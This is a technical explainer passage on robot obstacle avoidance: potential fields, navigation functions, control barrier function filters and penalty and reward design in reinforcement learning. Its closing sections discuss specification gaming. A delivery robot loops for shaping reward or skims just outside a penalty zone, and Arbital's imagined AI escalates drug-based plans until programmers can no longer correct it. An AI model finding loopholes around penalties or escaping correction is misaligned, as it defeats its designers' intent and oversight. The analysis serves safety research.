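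Rimon and Koditschek kept the formula and deformed the map. Their method covers star-shaped obstacles, meaning those with a centre that can be joined to every other point of the obstacle by a straight line inside it. Every convex shape qualifies, and so does a plus sign. The deformation slides points along the rays from that centre until the obstacle's outline becomes a circle. Each obstacle has a switching function, equal to 1 on its own outline and 0 on the others, which keeps the deformations from interfering with each other. The robot then uses the value of φ at its corresponding position in the deformed map, where the obstacles are round.

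This works because, by the chain rule, the slope in the real room is the slope in the round-obstacle room multiplied by an invertible matrix, so the two slopes are zero at corresponding points. Minima still correspond to minima and saddles to saddles.

*Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) extended the method to obstacles made of overlapping stars, as long as the overlaps don't form a closed loop. Three overlapping bars, for example, can form the kind of U-shaped dead end where CARMEL got caught. The method absorbs the outermost stars into their neighbours, layer by layer, until only single stars remain. In a simulated building floor plan, this took four rounds.

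The simulations had one minimum and one saddle near each internal obstacle, as the theory predicts. The theory requires large parameters to prevent false minima, but as the parameters increased, the valleys that led the robot around an obstacle moved so close to the obstacle's surface that the slope changed too abruptly for a real controller. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, cite a result that guarantees a smooth navigation function for any smoothly bounded free space, so the difficulty is finding one that a robot can use.

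### Harmonic potentials

Another way to rule out false minima is to require the potential V to satisfy Laplace's equation:

∂²V/∂x² + ∂²V/∂y² = 0

Functions that satisfy Laplace's equation are called harmonic. Their curvatures in any two perpendicular directions must cancel, so they can't have a minimum like the trap in front of the two pillars, where both curvatures were positive. They can't have flatter minima either, because the value of a harmonic function at any point equals its average over a circle around that point, and the value at a minimum is lower than the values around it. Saddle points are still possible, since a positive and a negative curvature can cancel.

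A planner typically fixes V at 1 on all walls and obstacles and at 0 at the goal. V then behaves like the steady temperature in a room with hot walls and one cold spot, and the robot moves toward the cold spot. The goal has to count as part of the boundary because a harmonic function with a minimum inside its domain must be constant (Loizou, 2011, *Closed Form Navigation Functions Based on Harmonic Potentials*).

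*Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning* (Pritamani, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an intuitive comparison of harmonic fields with Khatib's field. Khatib's field adds up the effects of all the obstacles as if each stood alone, whereas in a harmonic field an obstacle screens off whatever lies behind it.

The screening makes the field slow to compute. V usually has no formula, so a program divides the room into cells and repeatedly replaces the value in each free cell with the average of its four neighbours. Information about the goal spreads by at most one cell per pass, and the program has to solve for the whole room even if the robot needs only one route.

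Numerical precision is also a limit. In a long corridor with both walls held at 1, the difference between V and 1 shrinks by a factor of about 23 for every corridor width away from the goal. After about 12 widths, double precision can no longer distinguish V from 1, and the slope disappears. Pritamani and colleagues found that the original harmonic method from 1990 failed on large maps for this reason. Their program computes V near the goal, freezes those values, raises the value on the remaining walls and continues outward. With a small tolerance that keeps it from freezing flat areas, it found a path on all of 1,000 random maps of a million cells each. On a fast graphics card, these maps took 0.08 to 0.56 seconds each on average, depending on the settings, while maps of 100 million cells took 26 to 110 seconds. The assembled field is no longer exactly harmonic, and it is a conjecture that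 it has no local minima.

*Volumetric Harmonic Field Navigation for Quadrotors* (2026) handles small differences by solving for 1 − V on a logarithmic scale. It computes the field for a three-dimensional space before flight. This quickly becomes impractical in more dimensions, since a grid for an arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint would need a trillion cells.

### What the robot has to know in advance

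Khatib's robot needed only its distance from nearby obstacles, but a designer must know every obstacle's position and size to construct β. The deformations also require each obstacle's exact shape, and a harmonic planner needs a complete map. Rimon and Koditschek themselves called perfect advance information "obviously unrealistic".

Each room also needs its own tuning. If someone moves a chair, the threshold for k changes, and a harmonic planner has to solve its equation again. Pritamani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Florin Stoican and others in which suitable values of k were around 10¹⁷ even on simple maps, far too large for stable arithmetic.

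Loizou and Rimon (2021), in *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation*, remove much of this tuning. They shrink each obstacle to a point by a deformation and use the potential

ln ‖h − goal‖² − (1/k) Σ ln ‖h − Pᵢ‖²

where h is the robot's position on the deformed map and Pᵢ are the obstacle points. Each logarithm is harmonic in two dimensions, so the sum has no false minima for any k. The remaining danger is that the combined repulsion drives the robot off to infinity. Far away, the potential grows in proportion to 1 − M/k, so it is enough for k to exceed M, the number of obstacles.

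Counting obstacles is much easier than calculating a threshold from their positions. When the robot detects a new obstacle, it adds a term and sets k to one more than the number found so far. In simulation, a robot that could detect obstacles only within 1 metre and a 60-degree field of view discovered six on its way and reached the goal. The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot remembers them. It also assumes that the robot gets each obstacle's full shape and orientation on first detection, although a real sensor usually picks up only the near side.

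A robot can also build the map first. In *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths* (2025), a robot mapped a 40-by-30-metre office with a laser scanner, and the program modelled 24 obstacles from the scans. Computing a suitable harmonic field for a new start and goal then took 6.7 seconds on average, which is fast enough to plan a trip but too slow to react to someone stepping into the corridor.

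Machine learning can replace some of the manual design without bringing back the traps. Shaffer, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning*, train a network to choose two positive numbers at each point of a map, a conductivity K and a running cost c. A conventional solver then finds z, a measure of how desirable each point is, from

∇·(K∇z) − cz = −source at the goal

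and the potential is −log z. A false minimum of the potential would be a peak of z away from the goal. At a peak, the first term can't be positive, but the equation requires it to equal cz, which is positive. Whatever positive numbers the network chooses, the exact solution has no false minimum, so a badly trained network can produce a poor route but not a trap.

The researchers trained the network to reproduce the shortest travel distance to the goal. On mazes more complex than those in training, its average error was 7.4 percent, compared with 42 to 45 percent for five networks that predicted the potential directly from coordinates. They also flew a small quadrotor through two layouts unlike the training examples, which contained only a single circular or rectangular obstacle. It reached the goal both times without a collision. The program had the complete layout in advance, and an external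 motion-capture system tracked the quadrotor. The researchers leave building the map from onboard sensors to future work.

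## Safety filters that replace the penalty with a constraint

Navigation functions remove traps by reshaping the potential, which usually requires a map. A safety filter needs only the distance and direction of nearby obstacles, as Khatib's field did, but it takes the obstacles out of the objective. One program computes the velocity that would take the robot to its goal if there were no obstacles. The filter then changes that velocity as little as possible while keeping the robot inside a safe set.

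### The rate condition

The usual filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. Near a pillar, h can be the distance to the pillar's surface minus a safety margin.

Checking that h is positive is not enough, because h is still positive for a robot driving at full speed one centimetre from the pillar. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

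dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses a positive number α. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the pillar may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second. At the edge, the robot may not approach at all. If a disturbance pushes the robot past the edge, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to increase, so the robot returns.

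For a robot that sets its velocity v directly, h changes at the rate n·v, where n is the unit vector pointing away from the obstacle. At every instant, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖v − v_des‖² subject to n·v ≥ −αh

Here v_des is the desired velocity. The permitted velocities fill one side of a straight line, so the solution is either v_des itself or the nearest point on that line:

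v = v_des, if n·v_des ≥ −αh

v = v_des − (n·v_des + αh) n, otherwise

The filter cuts the speed of approach to αh and leaves the sideways motion alone.

The correction points away from the obstacle, like a repulsive force. *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a sum of attraction and repulsion in which the optimization chooses the weights. A potential field has a fixed penalty weight, while the filter recalculates the weight at every instant and uses the smallest one that satisfies the limit, often zero. The limit also holds at every instant, whereas a limit on accumulated cost would let the robot come too close for a while.

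### Potential fields as a special case

Singletary and colleagues prove that any repulsive potential that rises without limit at the obstacle can be turned into a control barrier function:

h = 1/(1 + U_rep) − δ

where δ is a small positive number. Far from the obstacle, U_rep is zero and h is close to 1. Close to the surface, U_rep is huge and h drops below zero. The proof has to show that h has a slope at the edge of the safe set, which follows because the potential keeps rising toward the obstacle, and that some velocity always satisfies the rate condition, which is true if the robot can move in any direction. The attraction then supplies the desired velocity.

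This theorem turns the potential into a constraint, but it does not reproduce the motion of a robot that follows the field. Li and Sun try to recover that motion with a stricter constraint, which requires U_rep to fall at least as fast as the square of the repulsive force. In the solution to their optimization problem, the robot receives the full repulsion but loses the part of the attraction that points at the obstacle, so its motion matches the field only where the two forces are at right angles. The match is exact if the constraint instead requires the robot to approach the obstacle no faster than it would under the field. A potential field is therefore equivalent to a filter with a stricter limit than safety requires, and it can push a robot back when the robot only needs to slow down.

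### The same tasks without oscillation

Singletary and colleagues tested a robot with a safety filter on the two-obstacle task where a robot using a potential field had got stuck at one range and oscillated at another. The filtered robot reached the goal without oscillating at every value of α they tried, and it strayed less from the direct path.

The oscillation disappears because, under the formula, the permitted speed of approach near an obstacle changes by only α for every metre, however small the safety margin is. In a simulation with time steps of one millisecond, α could be as high as 1,000 without a single step carrying the robot past the safety boundary, whereas the field that oscillated had a curvature of 10,000.

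A robot that takes time to change its velocity needs more care. When Singletary and colleagues simulated one, it stayed safe at α = 0.5 and α = 1 but not at α = 2. If the robot corrects its velocity with gain K while driving straight at an obstacle, h obeys

h″ + Kh′ + Kαh = 0

and falls below zero unless α is at most K/4. This resembles CARMEL's problem, in which the robot's response lagged behind the steering command. A filter that includes the robot's real dynamics in the constraint can restore the guarantee.

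Singletary and colleagues also compared the two methods on a quadrotor that had to reach a point 5 metres ahead. They tuned the potential field until it no longer caused oscillations in practical cases, but left the filter at α = 1 with a margin of 0.3 metres. The five tests used a pair of offset obstacles, a single obstacle half in the way, a doorway 1 metre wide, a doorway 0.7 metres wide, and a wall too large to get past.

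In simulation, the field oscillated at the narrow doorway and the wall, and it failed to reach the goal in both cases. The filter never oscillated. On the real quadrotor, which detected obstacles with an onboard laser scanner, the field oscillated much more than in simulation and again failed at the narrow doorway. With the filter, the quadrotor flew through the doorway, although the filter's margins left only 10 centimetres to spare. At the wall, the filter stopped the quadrotor before it hit anything but did not get it to the other side.

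### A gap, a pillar and a wall

The closed-form solution shows which traps a filter removes. One example is the pair of pillars that stopped the robot under Khatib's field, with the goal at (0, 0), a desired velocity that points at the goal, α = 1 and one constraint for each pillar. At x = 2.85, where the field stopped the robot, each pillar's surface is 0.60 metres away, so the filter lets the robot approach each pillar at up to 0.60 metres per second. About 77 percent of its forward motion is toward each pillar, so it can drive forward at 0.78 metres per second. It slows to 0.61 at x = 2.44, then speeds up and passes through the gap. If the designer requires more than 0.2 metres of clearance, the filter closes the gap and the robot stops in front of it, even though the way around the outside is still open.

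Suppose a single pillar of radius 0.5 stands at (2, 0), directly in the robot's way. At the near edge, (2.5, 0), the desired velocity points straight into the pillar. The filter removes all of that motion, so the robot stops. But if the robot is slightly to one side, the desired velocity also has a small part along the edge, which the filter keeps. This carries the robot further to the same side, and a sideways error of one millimetre grows tenfold about every 0.6 seconds. The stopping point is therefore unstable, and in practice the robot slides round the pillar.

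If a wall along x = 2 replaces the pillar and extends 3 metres to either side, a robot that reaches the wall at y = 1 has a desired velocity of (−2, −1). The filter removes the −2 and keeps the −1, so the robot slides toward y = 0, the point directly opposite the goal, and stops there. It slides to the same place from any other point on that side of the wall, so the stopping point is stable.

The filter uses only the current position and desired velocity, so it has no information about where the wall ends. The desired velocity never includes a temporary move away from the goal. Removing the blocked part of that velocity can therefore leave the robot stationary, even though moving along the wall is permitted and useful. The robot is then in a state-space trap, although the objective contains no penalty.

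### Which stopping points are stable

These stopping points can occur only at the edge of the safe set. Anywhere inside it, the rate condition does not require the robot to stand still, so the filter would let it move. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of systems. It also shows that tuning α can change how a robot approaches the wall but does not move the stopping points.

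Whether an equilibrium at an obstacle's edge is stable depends on curvature. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) compare the curvature of the edge with that of the goal function's level curve, along which the remaining cost is constant. If the cost is distance to the goal, the level curves are circles around the goal. Sliding sideways lowers the cost at a small pillar, because the pillar curves more sharply than the circle that touches it, but not at a flat wall, which curves less than the circle.

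Even a round obstacle can trap a robot if the goal function weights errors in one direction more heavily than in another. Reis and colleagues simulated a controller that treated safety as a hard constraint and progress toward the goal as a soft one, with sideways errors weighted six times as heavily as forward ones. A robot starting at (4, 4), well away from an obstacle of radius 1.5 centered at (0, 3), got stuck on the obstacle's edge.

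For one bounded obstacle in a plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that if every stopping point is either stable or a saddle, there is exactly one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. The best case is a single saddle, as with the round pillar. A peanut-shaped obstacle has a stable point at its waist, where the robot gets caught between the two lobes. They also found another concave obstacle where a robot with only one control input has a stable stopping point under every linear controller that would reach the goal in open space. They did not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids it.

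A robot can get trapped even when nothing stands between it and its goal. In one example, a controller steers a robot in a round room outward before curving it in toward the goal. The wall blocks the outward swing, and the robot stops against it.

### Adding sideways motion

Gonçalves and colleagues propose a remedy that forces the robot to go around. They add a second constraint,

T·v ≥ β(D)

where D is the distance to the obstacle and T points along its surface, at right angles to n. A simple choice is β = a − bD, with a and b positive. Near the obstacle β is positive, so the robot has to move sideways at no less than that speed. Further away β is negative and the constraint soon stops mattering. At the flat wall, this carries the robot past the point opposite the goal and on toward the wall's end, although its distance to the goal increases on the way. The virtual hill of Park and colleagues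 also makes a robot follow an outline, but only after the robot has become stuck.

They prove that the two constraints never conflict, as long as the robot can move in any direction at a speed above β(0), and that the resulting velocity changes continuously. Apart from the goal, the robot can stop only where β is exactly zero and the desired velocity points directly against the required circulation. A round pillar has one such point beside it, and linearizing the motion there shows that it is a saddle. The theorem does not rule out a stable stopping point for other shapes, and it does not prove that the robot reaches its goal.

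The designer also has to choose a direction in advance, such as clockwise, and it may be the longer way around the obstacle. The theory covers only a single obstacle in a space with an even number of dimensions. In an odd number of dimensions, the hairy ball theorem implies that any continuous sideways direction must vanish somewhere.

In simulation, the method moved a four-jointed arm around a disc that had stopped it under the ordinary filter. It also guided five flying robots to their goals, past one another and several obstacles, after the ordinary filter had left them stuck. The robots' combined positions have 15 dimensions, so Gonçalves and colleagues used a workaround that the proofs do not cover. They merged 90 distance and position limits into one smooth function.

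### Later remedies

Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, also deal with robots that keep circling or oscillating beside an obstacle, which they call dysfunctional circulation. Their filter also guides the robot along the obstacle's surface, and they prove that the robot reaches its goal, even around concave obstacles. The proof assumes that the robot has accurate information about nearby obstacles and that its motor limits always leave it a permitted action. Unlike the circulation constraint, their method also works for robots that cannot move directly sideways, such as cars. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) extends the method to hollows that people form with one another or with a wall, like the one in front of the two chatting colleagues.

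Another option is to change the desired velocity. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the controller together with its filter. Before training, some robots got stuck at a round obstacle. Afterwards, every simulated robot reached the goal. Judging from their paths, the only remaining stopping point appeared to be an unstable one, which is the best a linear controller can achieve at such an obstacle.

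A well-designed penalty can achieve much the same as a constraint. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees*, penalize only the part of the velocity that points toward or away from the obstacle:

minimize ½‖v − v_des‖² + ½ψ(n·v)²

The weight ψ is zero far from the obstacle and grows without limit as the robot reaches the safety margin while moving toward the obstacle. The solution is v = v_des − [ψ/(1 + ψ)](n·v_des)n, which removes all motion toward the obstacle at the margin. The robot provably stays safe and reaches its goal from almost every starting point if, at each stopping point, the obstacle's edge curves more than the goal function's level surface in at least one direction. A flat wall fails this condition, so it traps the robot here too.

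Many robots therefore use a planner to choose the route and a filter only to check each movement. If the planner has mapped the wall, the desired velocity points around its end, and the filter barely changes it. Xue and Figueroa caution that a filter can still stop such a robot when the planned motion conflicts with the safety constraint, especially near concave obstacles.

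## How penalties work for an agent that plans ahead

A robot that follows Khatib's field stops in front of an obstacle because it doesn't compare whole routes, and neither does a safety filter. A planner adds up the objective along each route to the goal, including penalties, and picks the route with the lowest total. A short proof shows that a robot with an exact planner can't get caught in a state-space trap, however many local minima the penalties create.

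### The cost-to-go

The cost-to-go of a state x, written G(x), is the lowest total cost at which the robot can get from x to the goal. It obeys

G(x) = min over actions u of [ l(x, u) + G(x′) ]

where l(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x, including any penalty, and x′ is the state that follows. Suppose that every action costs something and that the robot can reach the goal from x, so that G(x) is finite. If u is the action that gives the minimum, then

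G(x′) = G(x) − l(x, u) < G(x)

Every state except the goal therefore has a next state with a lower cost-to-go, so G's only local minimum is at the goal. If every step costs at least 0.1, a robot that starts with a cost-to-go of 5 reaches the goal within 50 steps.

LaValle's *Navigation functions* (2020) builds this property into the definition of a navigation function for discrete problems. The function must be zero at the goal and infinite where the goal is out of reach. From every other state, it must decrease at the next state. LaValle's example is an airport terminal where gate numbers increase with distance from the exit, so a passenger can leave by walking toward lower numbers. A smooth navigation function must have saddle points if there is an obstacle in the room, but the cost-to-go doesn't have to be smooth. It has a crease behind a pillar, where the routes to the left and right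 have the same cost and the robot can take either.

In the example of the two colleagues chatting in the corridor, the robot is in the hollow in front of them. It loses 1 point each time it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and another 10 for entering the gap between the colleagues. The door is one move beyond the gap, or seven moves away by the back hallway.

| Next move | Cost of the move | Cost-to-go afterwards | Total |
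|---|---|---|---|
| Forward into the gap | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Back toward the hallway | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Wait | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The robot backs out of the hollow and takes the hallway. It has to include the cost of the move in the comparison, because the gap has the lowest cost-to-go of the three. Comparing the cost-to-go alone is enough if every move costs the same, as LaValle notes, but a penalty usually gives some moves a higher cost than others.

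### When a planner still stops

The proof assumes that the robot knows where each action leads and what it costs. A robot with an outdated map may drive to a hallway that someone has locked. If the effects of actions are random, the same argument applies to average costs, but the robot has to know the probabilities.

The robot also needs enough computing power. LaValle (2020), in *Computing navigation functions*, uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the goal and at each step settles the remaining state with the shortest weighted distance to it. This is quick for an office floor, but the grid for an arm with six joints is far too large. Starting with one route and improving it by small changes needs less computation. *Efficient Algorithms* warns that with obstacles, this local optimization can have several local minima far worse than the best route. The robot may then follow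 a poor route to the end, or stop because its planner never found a route worth taking.

The robot must also lose points for waiting. Without that deduction, waiting in the hollow would total 7 points, the same as backing out, and a robot that broke ties in favour of waiting would stay there forever. Discounting can also keep a robot waiting forever. With a deduction of 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting forever loses only 20 points in total, so a robot that must incur a penalty of 30 on its next step to make any progress does better to wait.

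Finally, the cost-to-go assumes that the robot must eventually reach the goal. If it can give up instead, as the delivery robot can, and the total cost of even the lowest-cost route exceeds the reward for the delivery, an exact planner stands still, which is an inaction optimum.

### How large a penalty has to be

A planner can also find ways to profit from breaking a rule if the penalty is too small. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a penalty that rules this out. In their set-up, an agent that enters a forbidden state stays there and loses C points at every step from then on. They also count a state as unsafe if a violation has become unavoidable, as when a car is still several metres from a pedestrian but going too fast to stop.

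Suppose that a violation follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable, and that the task pays between r_min and r_max per step. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then pays C forever. With a discount factor γ, this is worth

[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, worth r_min/(1 − γ). Safety is always the better choice if the second amount is larger than the first, which gives

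C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.95 and H = 10, the bound is 1/0.599 − 1, or about 0.67 per step. Ten steps of top reward total 8.0 points after discounting, and the penalties that follow subtract at least as much. An equivalent single penalty, applied on entering the forbidden state, would be about 13.4 points.

The required penalty grows exponentially with H, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. If an unsafe action took 100 steps to end in a violation, C would have to be above 168. With γ = 0.99, C would only have to be above 1.73 for the same delay, since the agent gives more weight to the future. The formula gives a larger penalty than most tasks need, because it compares the best possible unsafe course with the worst possible safe one.

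Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must learn how their world works. The agent's learned model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent assumes the worst of them will occur. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this assumption, the agent's choice is safe. In practice, they averaged over several learned models instead, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious and hampered exploration. They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, where a violation usually meant falling over. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, it earned similar rewards to several methods that learned without a model, with far fewer violations.

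A penalty above the bound doesn't have to make the agent overly cautious. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study deterministic systems in which failure follows within a limited time once it is unavoidable. They prove that some finite penalty always makes the best policy both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. Every larger penalty has the same effect, because a safe policy never incurs it. The delivery robot's penalty for closeness is different because even an acceptable trip down the corridor incurs it, so a larger λ makes that trip less worthwhile.

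The advantage disappears if the robot can't rule out failure. Suppose even a careful delivery has a one in a thousand chance of a collision, and is otherwise worth 8 points. A collision penalty above about 8,000 points then makes it better to stay at the depot. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that permit a small risk, where there may be no fixed penalty that reliably gives the intended policy.

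Jiang, Mai and colleagues use a related idea for limits on accumulated cost. They add the cost so far to the state description, so that the penalty can apply only to trips that break the limit. The penalty of Massiani and colleagues is likewise zero for a safe policy.

Choosing penalties efficiently is harder than making them large enough. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) considers a designer who wants to keep an agent from taking certain actions while changing the rewards as little as possible and preserving performance on the original task. Finding even an approximately optimal change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

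### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that would make an agent as safe as possible whatever its task. Entering a forbidden state ends the attempt, and the agent receives the penalty once. An agent is as safe as possible when it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in a forbidden state, which may be above zero because actions can have random effects.

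Their formula depends on two properties of the agent's world. The diameter, D, is the largest number of steps an attempt can take on average, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. Controllability, written K here, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of avoiding a forbidden state. It is 1 in a deterministic world and falls toward 0 as outcomes become more random. The penalty is

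(R_max − R_min) × D / K

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards per step. If this amount is less severe than R_min itself, the agent receives R_min instead. A long task needs a larger penalty because the agent can save more by ending it early. When actions have little influence on safety, the penalty also has to be larger, since a safer choice then reduces the risk only slightly.

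An example world has four states: a start, a middle state, a goal and a forbidden state. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary step. From the start, one action leads to the middle state and the other to the forbidden state, but with probability p their effects are swapped. From the middle state, either action leads to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

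At p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and loses 2 points. If the penalty for entering the forbidden state is only 1 point, the best policy is to go straight into it and end the task. Any penalty above 2 makes the agent take the safe route. The formula gives the same threshold, since D is 2 and K is 1.

At p = 0.25, K falls to 0.5 and the formula gives 4. However, the agent now needs an average of 1.33 steps to leave the middle state, so reaching the goal by that route takes 2.33 steps on average. Either action at the start can lead to this route or to the penalty, but the safer action is less likely to lead to the penalty, so it is the best choice once the penalty exceeds 2.33. A penalty of 4 is more than enough, but no penalty can bring the agent's chance of ending in the forbidden state below 25 percent.

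The 2023 version presented the formula as exact. In a revised version, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) use the diameter and controllability only to set upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty, and they prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), relies on a rule from the 2023 algorithm. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight. If an agent's estimates run from −3 to 10, it loses 13 points for entering a forbidden state.

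The rule leaves out controllability, so the penalty can start too low in a random environment. Accidents then lower some of the value estimates, which widens the gap and raises the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a lava pit, where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. The agent learned a larger penalty when random actions were more frequent.

They also tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 on the same grid, where the agent slipped on a quarter of its moves. Policies trained with small penalties entered the lava, and large penalties slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, even though it doesn't change the best policy. An exact planner would still find that policy, but a learner may need many more attempts or never find it.

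The Minmax analysis also rules out inaction by assuming that any policy that might never finish has a value of negative infinity, so the agent can't avoid risk by standing still. In the office, where the delivery robot can stay at the depot without penalty, a collision penalty chosen to minimize collisions would often keep it there.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Many designers add rewards to help an agent learn, but these rewards can unintentionally change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point for every metre it moves toward the door, with no extra penalty for moving away. It loses 0.1 points per metre driven, so it gains 0.8 points each time it backs up a metre and drives forward again. It can repeat this indefinitely and never deliver the parcel.

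Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of added rewards to a missing condition. The added reward should be a difference in potential between one state and the next:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state. This is called potential-based shaping. Over a trip from state s₀ to a final state s_T, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted total reduces to

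γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for all policies that start from the same state, so their ranking doesn't change. If Φ were the negative of the delivery robot's distance to the door, the robot would lose reward for backing up and would no longer gain by driving back and forth. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still add reward. However, no policy can raise its total by looping.

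*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other added reward, except one that only rescales the existing rewards, can change the best policy in some problem unless the designer knows more about the rewards or how the world behaves.

A penalty usually fails this condition because the agent never gets it back. Suppose the designers try to keep the robot away from people by setting Φ to −5 within a metre of a person and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 points as it comes close and regains them as it leaves, so it has no new reason to keep its distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 4.95 on entering, gains 0.05 for every further step it stays, and gains 5 on leaving, and the discounted total is still zero.

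If a collision ends the trip, the robot has no chance to regain what it loses, but Φ must be zero in final states, which rules out any penalty for the collision. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses this condition. If a designer sets Φ to −5 at the collision anyway, the robot receives an ordinary penalty that it never recovers. This can change the best policy, which is normally the reason for adding a penalty. The best policy stays the same only if it already avoids collisions.

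Researchers have tried to get around the restriction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any added reward into a potential-based form, and a 2022 result showing that the conversion can still change the best policy. The 2022 work instead reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training. This suits a reward that serves as a hint, but it would also remove a penalty on a forbidden outcome from the final objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not try to preserve the best policy, and states that its rewards are not guaranteed to do so. A language model writes these rewards, which can include penalties for stagnation.

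Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include Φ. Shaping is therefore a first guess about which states are good. A good guess can greatly speed up learning, but an exact planner doesn't need one. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the best action in every state has a shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative shaped reward. Even a myopic agent then acts optimally, for the same reason that a robot can follow the cost-to-go without getting stuck.

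### The nearest unblocked strategy

A planner can also defeat the purpose of a penalty without incurring it. Suppose the designers don't want the delivery robot to disturb people, so they penalize it for coming within a metre of anyone. The corridor is just wide enough for the robot to pass at 1.01 metres. Doing so adds half a metre to the direct route, which now scores 7.95, while the detour through the back hallway scores 5. The robot therefore drives past people at full speed, just outside the limit. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 makes no difference because the penalty never applies.

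*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a general problem with penalties. If designers penalize an agent's best plan because it is unacceptable, the next-best plan may be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the original objective, so similar behaviour is likely to score highly too.

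Arbital illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every listed drug, it looks for a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty works until the AI discovers more options. Eventually it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer correct it.

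The robot at 1.01 metres has found the best policy for its objective, not a local minimum, so a better search would only help it find such policies sooner. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because the robot's policy doesn't trigger it. Hao's simulated arm likewise kept skimming the pillars under a much larger penalty. An inaction optimum is also the true best policy, but it arises because the penalty outweighs the reward from every useful option, not because the penalty misses a harmful one.

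The argument applies only if the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, so that it finds substitutes for a blocked plan. The world must also offer more substitutes than the designers can list. Arbital's counterexample is noughts and crosses, where checking every square confirms that none is a near-copy of the centre. For a delivery robot, designers can cover collisions fairly completely because the distance to the nearest person is easy to define. "Disturbing people" is much harder to define, because a robot can also do it by driving too fast, making noise or waiting outside someone's door. Finally, the objective must leave out something the designers care about. Otherwise the substitute would be acceptable and they wouldn't need the penalty.

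Human behaviour gives the argument some support. When a government bans a profitable practice, companies often switch to a similar one that barely complies, as Arbital notes. But this doesn't show how often AI agents will do the same, or that they will always choose the closest substitute. If the second-best plan is quite different from the best, such as taking a hallway nearly as short as the corridor, blocking the best plan may be enough.

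One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that people who write such patches know their systems well enough to make the patches fairly general, and to recognize when they should fix the underlying model instead. This objection is reasonable for a robot whose options change little, but weaker for an agent that keeps gaining abilities, because its designers would have to anticipate plans that neither they nor the agent have thought of yet.

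In the comments on Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the reasoning but thinks it unlikely that anyone will build an advanced system that maximizes an explicit goal minus an improvised penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as a reason to reject such designs and expects sensible developers to work on others. One alternative is an agent that chooses actions according to how much a person would approve of them. The reply in the comments is that such agents will probably also end up searching a rich set of options for the highest score. Both sides expect the penalty to fail in a system that maximizes a badly specified goal, and they disagree mostly about which systems people will build.

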